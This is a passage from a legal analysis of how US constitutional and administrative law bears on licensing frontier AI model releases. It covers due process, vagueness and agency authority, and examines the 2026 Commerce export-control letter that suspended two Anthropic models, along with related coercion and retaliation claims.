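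The American AI Security Act does well on two of the six clauses, deadline and silence, if a court considers its criteria neutral. Its weak point is the duty to follow the NSA's recommendations. Few judges would see a First Amendment problem if the NSA advised Tamarack to protect its servers better. But if it advised Tamarack to remove a subject from the training data, a federal agency would be deciding what the model could discuss. To prevent that, the Commerce Department's regulations would have to limit what the NSA may recommend.

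### Due process and the moment an interest vests

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states. A license can be property, so an agency may have to give the license holder notice, a hearing and an impartial decision. It is difficult to decide when a developer has an interest that due process protects.

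In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his contract promised him nothing after that year. To have that right, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find such a claim before a model exists. But a developer may spend heavily on design and data beforehand, so Mark and Scher advise Congress to state at which stage an entitlement begins. They also suggest that licenses expire, to avoid creating a permanent entitlement.

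Both suggestions affect how a licensing law fares under the speech cases. A qualified applicant has a strong claim of entitlement if the statute says the office "shall" grant a license whenever a model passes certain tests, but little claim if the statute leaves the decision to officials. A standard that satisfies *Lakewood* therefore tends to strengthen the applicant's due process claim too. Expiring licenses, by contrast, limit the developer's property interest but raise the *Lakewood* majority's concern about annual permits.

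Once a protected interest exists, judges weigh three factors under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake under the current procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government of providing that safeguard. If an agency revoked the license for Tamarack's hosted model, the company could immediately lose most of its income. The risk of a mistake would also be high as long as experts disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. Both factors favor a hearing before revocation.

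*Bell v. Burson* (1971) supports the same conclusion. Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A child rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and because he had no insurance, the state moved to suspend his license unless he deposited money to cover her claim. It would not consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that before suspending his license, Georgia had to determine whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against him.

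In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let the city condemn poultry without a prior hearing because it considered the poultry rotten and the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher reason that a dangerous model is a greater threat than bad food. That comparison supports a brief emergency suspension under the Kill Switch Act better than an indefinite one. The hearing should follow within days, because officials may have only a disputed test result for a model, whereas inspectors can smell rotten poultry.

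### Vague terms

Due process also requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to guard against arbitrary enforcement. Courts are stricter about vagueness when a law carries criminal penalties or affects speech.

A planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar illustrates the problem. It would permanently ban developing "artificial superintelligence", which a summary quoted by WLRN defines partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A pocket calculator exceeds human performance at arithmetic, and a chess program at chess. A developer would need to know which tasks count and whether to compare its model with an average person or the best expert. Otherwise, it could commit an offense unknowingly, and a prosecutor could choose whom to charge.

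Licensing can reduce this problem because a developer can ask before it acts. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to the phrase, noting that a business can often clear up uncertainty by asking officials. Under our draft statute, Tamarack could apply and find out whether the office thinks its model poses an "unreasonable risk". "Unreasonable risk" might therefore survive a vagueness challenge if weights are not speech. If weights are speech, letting officials settle the meaning case by case gives them the discretion that *Lakewood* condemned.

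### When an agency lacks a clear statute

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it shift electricity production from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given it that power. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

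Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, but not general-purpose models. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency, to make developers report on large models. Mark and Scher think the act might support collecting information, but that it was written to increase the supply of critical goods, not to keep a product off the market. Biden's order was revoked before anyone challenged it.

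A statute that expressly creates a license removes most of this difficulty, which is one advantage all the bills have over an executive order. But the agency still could not stretch the statute's terms. The draft statute covers publishing weights, so if the office decided that selling hosted access was "publication", Tamarack could argue in court that Congress had not said so.

Writing the rules could take longer than training a model. The White House budget office can review a major proposed rule for up to 90 days and the final version for another 90, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these stages can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. A separate law requires approval before an agency sends the same questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval takes up to 208 days, although the steps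 they list add up to 268.

They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this. The exemption would help an office keep up with new models. But standards that change every few months are hard to call definite, and public comment can help an agency discover that a test is flawed. Congress could write the main tests into the statute and let the office adjust the passing scores after a short comment period. Any change should apply only to later applications. Otherwise, Tamarack could train a model to meet one standard and be judged by another.

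### The policy dispute

The main reason to license releases is that some harms cannot be repaired. A court can fine Tamarack after criminals use its weights to make a pathogen, but it cannot recall the weights or revive the victims. Smith similarly argues against waiting for liability suits to address harms.

Opponents can answer that this reasoning fits published weights much better than hosted models, which a company can shut down in minutes. They can also object that licensing depends on reliable tests. Smith concedes that the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage and that developers still find new capabilities after release. There is still a case for licensing the most dangerous releases of weights, because even an imperfect test can catch a model that plainly fails. But both objections weaken the case for making every hosted model wait for a license, particularly if the government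 already has a narrow emergency power.

Licensing could also protect the companies that already lead the industry. Smith himself warns that complicated or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few. Supporters reply that a high computing threshold exempts small companies, and that a developer able to train a model above it can afford to apply. This addresses the cost of applying but not the conditions of the license. Smith would consider requiring license holders to monitor what goes into and comes out of their models after deployment. Developers that publish weights could not comply because they cannot see how others use them, so the condition would in effect ban open publication and leave the market to companies that sell access to hosted models, which they can monitor.

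The other fear is political abuse. An administration that controls releases could hold up a company that criticizes it, or hint that a more flattering chatbot would get its license sooner. Definite standards and a rule that silence means approval make it difficult to openly refuse a license for such reasons. A developer could also claim a denial of equal protection if the office treated it worse than its competitors for no rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to pursue such a claim after her village demanded a 33-foot strip of land to connect her to the water supply but had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet.

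These protections work less well against informal pressure. Congress could reduce that pressure by taking the final decision away from the agency. Senate negotiators have discussed involving the federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They had not settled how much power the government would have. Tamarack could publish its model unless the government proved its case, if the law required officials to persuade a judge first. If the company could only sue afterwards, officials could keep the model off the market while the court decided.

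## Federal control of model releases without a licensing statute

In the summer of 2026, federal officials kept three frontier models from most of their intended users, although Congress had passed none of the bills that would authorize this. They stopped two Anthropic models with an export control letter, and OpenAI limited the release of a third at the government's request. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning official control over releases that works like a license without a statute. The administration describes its program as voluntary.

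### From a voluntary program to an export order

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and on June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" and gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Participating developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

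At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company turned off both models for everyone.

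Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says that officials had described, only orally, a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its product, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check the company's claims.

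On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license. He wrote that safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A letter of June 30 ended the license requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), 18 days after the restrictions began.

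OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on June 26, but only to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had requested the limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* went further and called them "government-approved". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved one. Altman's statement and the Axios report both appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

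An official told CBS News that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### How a rule about foreigners reached American users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Companies can usually work out from published rules whether they need a license. But BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Its competitors may not know about the letter.

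BIS can also issue such a letter quickly. Its head, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that BIS does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to do so, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review export license applications, so BIS can impose a license requirement more easily than a company can get a license.

Suppose Tamarack received the same letter about its chatbot. The letter would take the chatbot off the American market in four steps:

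1. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
2. The letter would therefore cover a French student in Boston, and a Canadian engineer in Tamarack's own office who is in the country on a work visa.
3. Tamarack can block users in Paris by their internet addresses, but this would not tell it which users in Boston are French.
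4. Every answer to the wrong person could bring a penalty, so Tamarack would have to shut the service until it could check each user's status.

Because the letter covered foreign nationals in the United States, an export rule had the effect of a domestic recall. A letter that covered only users located in China and Russia would have been much less disruptive, since Tamarack could have blocked those countries and kept serving everyone else.

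### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order arrived, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a later essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more doubtful about the authority.

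The essay's main objection concerns the word "release", because a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A user who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and using a hosted model looks much like using other cloud software.

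Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a release.

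The letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce would struggle to explain how that regulation applies to the French student in Boston. It would have a better argument about a foreign employee who can copy the weights, because weights probably are technology.

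Anthropic might also invoke an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. But that is in tension with its best argument, which is that it has not released the model to customers because they never receive it. If they never receive it, Anthropic has hardly disseminated the model's software to them either. A developer that had published its weights could use the exception more easily.

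Four House members, two from each party, put similar questions to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence Commerce had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. It also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, according to the letter, the statute requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

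### Getting an export decision before a judge

A court may not consider even a strong argument about the word "release". People who think an agency has misread a statute usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that law in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but it helps only plaintiffs who can bring the question to court.

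A plaintiff has two narrower routes left. The first is to claim that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim requires more than an ordinary legal error, and that the agency must have violated a specific statutory prohibition. Commerce's reading of "release" may be wrong and still not violate such a prohibition.

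The other route is a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge his dismissal, but the Court let him pursue constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly excluded them. A developer could likewise argue that an export letter violated the First Amendment, or that Commerce had denied it due process by giving no reasons and no hearing. Only the First Amendment argument depends on whether the model, or access to it, is speech. The government would respond to the due process argument by citing the emergency and cases such as *Ralls*, which let it keep classified evidence secret.

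Another obstacle is that once Commerce withdrew the June order, it could argue that any case about the order was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. The government has made this argument before. The Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) recounts that the government asked the court to dismiss the gun company's claims because the State Department no longer regulated exports of the files.

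That argument does not always succeed. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government had not shown that it would refrain from doing the same thing again. Kessler's testimony would help a developer here. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the path in the executive order, which would make it hard for BIS to claim that it has given up that power.

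### Is "de facto licensing" the right name?

The label has support on both the left and the right. The Center for American Progress uses it, and so does the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank more sympathetic to the administration's goals. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals opaque and "almost vibes-based".

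The three questions that identify a license, which head the columns below, have different answers for each model.

| Release | Could officials refuse? | Did the developer have to wait? | What if it went ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Yes, by denying an export license | Yes for foreign nationals, and in practice for everybody | Criminal and civil penalties |
| GPT-5.6, from June 26 | Not formally; they asked for a limited preview | It did wait, though no known order required it to | No known penalty, but possibly an export letter |
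| Later models under the framework | The executive order disclaims this power, and the framework is secret | If it takes part, it may give access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Commerce has hinted at export controls |

The June order was an actual license requirement. It was "de facto" only in that a license requirement for foreign users became a ban on American ones. Because the order came after release, it worked like a revocation. The "de facto" label fits GPT-5.6 if OpenAI waited because it feared similar treatment. The dates make that a reasonable inference, since the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that the government explicitly threatened OpenAI.

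The administration's defenders have a serious case. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, officials may have only hours to act before criminals start using it. After a newspaper reported that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said BIS had evaluated the risk and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Lutnick restored access in stages as the talks progressed, which is consistent with a real concern about safeguards. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

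A company can also have its own good reasons to cooperate. OpenAI might have wanted defenders to patch software before hackers got the model, or it might have valued the government's test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls the program voluntary, warns that developers could decline to take part and leave gaps in its coverage. That was a sensible reading of the order, but Kessler's remark about a week later makes refusal look much riskier.

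The accord that leading AI companies have signed with the White House is less like a license. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither commitment requires a company to wait for an official's decision before releasing a model.

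### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may criticize what people publish and try to persuade them to stop, but they may not use threats to achieve what the First Amendment forbids them to order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene and otherwise unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors notices listing books and magazines it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

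Max Silverstein, a wholesaler who supplied most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. The commission also gave its lists to the police, and an officer usually visited him afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed books and sent back unsold copies. Rhode Island argued that the notices were only advice and that he had been free to ignore them.

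The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from officials, and that the notices had worked as a prior restraint. Silverstein had no hearing beforehand and no prompt way to get a judge's opinion of a book. Brennan allowed private consultation when officials are genuinely trying to help a distributor comply with the law. An agency that finds a flaw in a model and works with its developer to fix it could rely on that passage.

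*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial regulation. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the office that registers AI developers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups.

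The Court unanimously let the NRA's First Amendment claim proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider four factors, none of which is essential: the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

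The evidence of coercion in the GPT-5.6 launch is mixed. The government used the language of a request, and the available accounts mention no penalty. But Commerce had power over OpenAI's exports and had just used the same power against Anthropic. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests he was reluctant but not necessarily afraid. A developer that received a similar request today would have a stronger claim of coercion because it could quote Kessler.

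It would have to prove four things to get a court order against further pressure:

1. The release is expression that the First Amendment protects. If a court treats it as conduct, *Bantam Books* does not apply, however heavy the pressure.
2. An official conveyed a threat and did not just give advice or share a concern.
3. The threat was meant to suppress or punish that expression.
4. The official is likely to do it again.

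The third point may be the hardest to prove, even for a developer that proves the first. Vullo allegedly disliked what the NRA said about guns, but officials who worry about hacking may not care about a model's opinions. A developer could answer that Rhode Island also had a legitimate aim, protecting children, and still lost because it pursued that aim by stopping the sale of books. That answer is good for a developer publishing weights with a research paper, but weaker for one offering a hosted product that officials want to limit only because it can break into computers.

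The wording of a request can decide the case. Suppose Tamarack plans to release a model on March 1, and an official calls a week before. If the official says that the NSA got the model to break into a test copy of a hospital network, and asks for ten days to help fix the problem, a court would probably treat the call as persuasion. If the official adds that Tamarack must remember what happened to Anthropic, the call starts to look like a threat, even though the concern is the same. If the official says that the delay will end when the chatbot stops mocking the president, Tamarack has a strong claim, because the official is using the threat to suppress an opinion.

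In each version, the official could later remember the call differently. Silverstein's notices came on paper, which made Rhode Island's conduct easy to prove.

### Why the company that complied may not sue

A developer that accepts a government request weakens any later claim that it was coerced. Anthropic told Commerce that it would work with the government on future releases, and OpenAI described its preview as part of its ongoing engagement with officials. Government lawyers would quote these statements to show that both companies had agreed freely. A developer could reply that it had been polite because it was under pressure, but a judge would have to decide which of its statements to believe.

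The available remedies are also poor. Federal law allows people to sue state officials, such as Vullo, for damages when those officials violate their constitutional rights, though immunity rules defeat many such claims. No similar statute covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages from a Border Patrol agent for First Amendment retaliation. OpenAI probably could not recover the income it lost before the broad launch. It could ask a judge to forbid future pressure, but it would need evidence that more was coming.

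A developer that sues over a delayed release will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Brennan's concern that licensing makes people soften what they say to please an official also applies to companies deciding whether to sue one. A frontier developer may release several models a year and also sell services to federal agencies. Losing a few days of sales often costs less than suing the agency that could stop the next release.

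Customers have less to fear, and one of them, Legion LegalTech, sued. The company had built its legal software on Fable 5, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the Commerce order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export control statute allows. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

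*Bantam Books* supports this kind of suit. Four publishers brought that case without the distributor, Silverstein, and the Court let them because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to sue. A customer that depends on one model may similarly have more reason to sue than a developer with several products. The customer can also cite *Lamont*, the case about foreign propaganda, to claim its own right to receive information.

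But a customer has to show that the government caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused particular removals or would cause more of them.

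Legion could meet that test for the June order, since Anthropic said it had turned off Fable only to obey it. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would find it harder. Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch is more direct evidence than any the *Murthy* plaintiffs had, but the customer could use the model by July and would have to show that officials were likely to delay another one it needed.

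### Retaliation and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic could also argue that the government restricted its models to punish it for its opinions. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and said so publicly. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that let agencies keep its products out of federal systems and contract work. EFF, a digital rights group, complains that the government has "repeatedly singled out one AI company".

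Two courts have reached different results on the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set one aside. She held that the statute did not cover Anthropic's conduct and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, 2–1. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

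Neither decision concerned the export order, but they show what a retaliation claim about a release would depend on. Anthropic would have to prove that Commerce would not have sent the letter without the company's public statements. Lin's finding would give it evidence of hostility elsewhere in the government. Commerce would answer that it was responding to a reported security flaw, that it ended the order within three weeks and that, while the order was still in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its release too. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a judge could well accept that explanation if the record supported it. But Commerce's letter gave no reasons, so both sides would have little record to rely on.

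A retaliation claim has one advantage over a claim based on *Bantam Books*. Anthropic would not have to establish that a model is speech, because the claim would rest on its statements about surveillance and weapons, which are plainly speech.

### Why secret rules are weak in theory and safe in practice

If releasing a model counts as expression, the government would find its present approach harder to defend than most of the bills in Congress. An unpublished framework cannot supply the written standards that *Lakewood* requires. It can't serve as a well-established practice either, since the government has used its powers on only a handful of models and has explained little about any of them. The executive order's 30-day limit applies to the government's early access, but the order sets no deadline for officials' decisions and gives developers no appeal. The encryption rules that the Ninth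 Circuit condemned in *Bernstein* at least gave applicants a published procedure.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials, before an election, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the same risk concerned the Court in *Lakewood*, where a mayor could have favored friendly newspapers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which large companies had read the framework by September but the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small laboratory could therefore unknowingly break a rule that its biggest competitors had seen.

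The government can fairly say that publishing its hacking tests would help hackers. This justifies keeping the test questions classified, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can object.

Who runs the tests also matters. Kessler told the House committee that assessment was the job of a small Commerce Department center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two unnamed former officials, had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more money and influence, but a court would be more likely to trust a refusal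 based on published work by independent specialists.

The features that make unwritten control weak under the First Amendment also protect it from lawsuits. If Congress passed a vague licensing statute, Tamarack could challenge it on its face the next day, without applying for a license. It cannot bring that challenge against a framework it has never seen, and the executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Shortly after Trump signed the order, Just Security, a legal website, predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit system without plausible statutory backing. But Commerce cited an existing export statute, and OpenAI complied with a request. The export order ended a week after Legion sued.

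A developer that wants to keep the option of suing should therefore ask officials to put any request in writing, with the reasons, the name of the official responsible and the consequences of refusing. Officials who are only offering advice should be able to confirm that the developer may ignore it.
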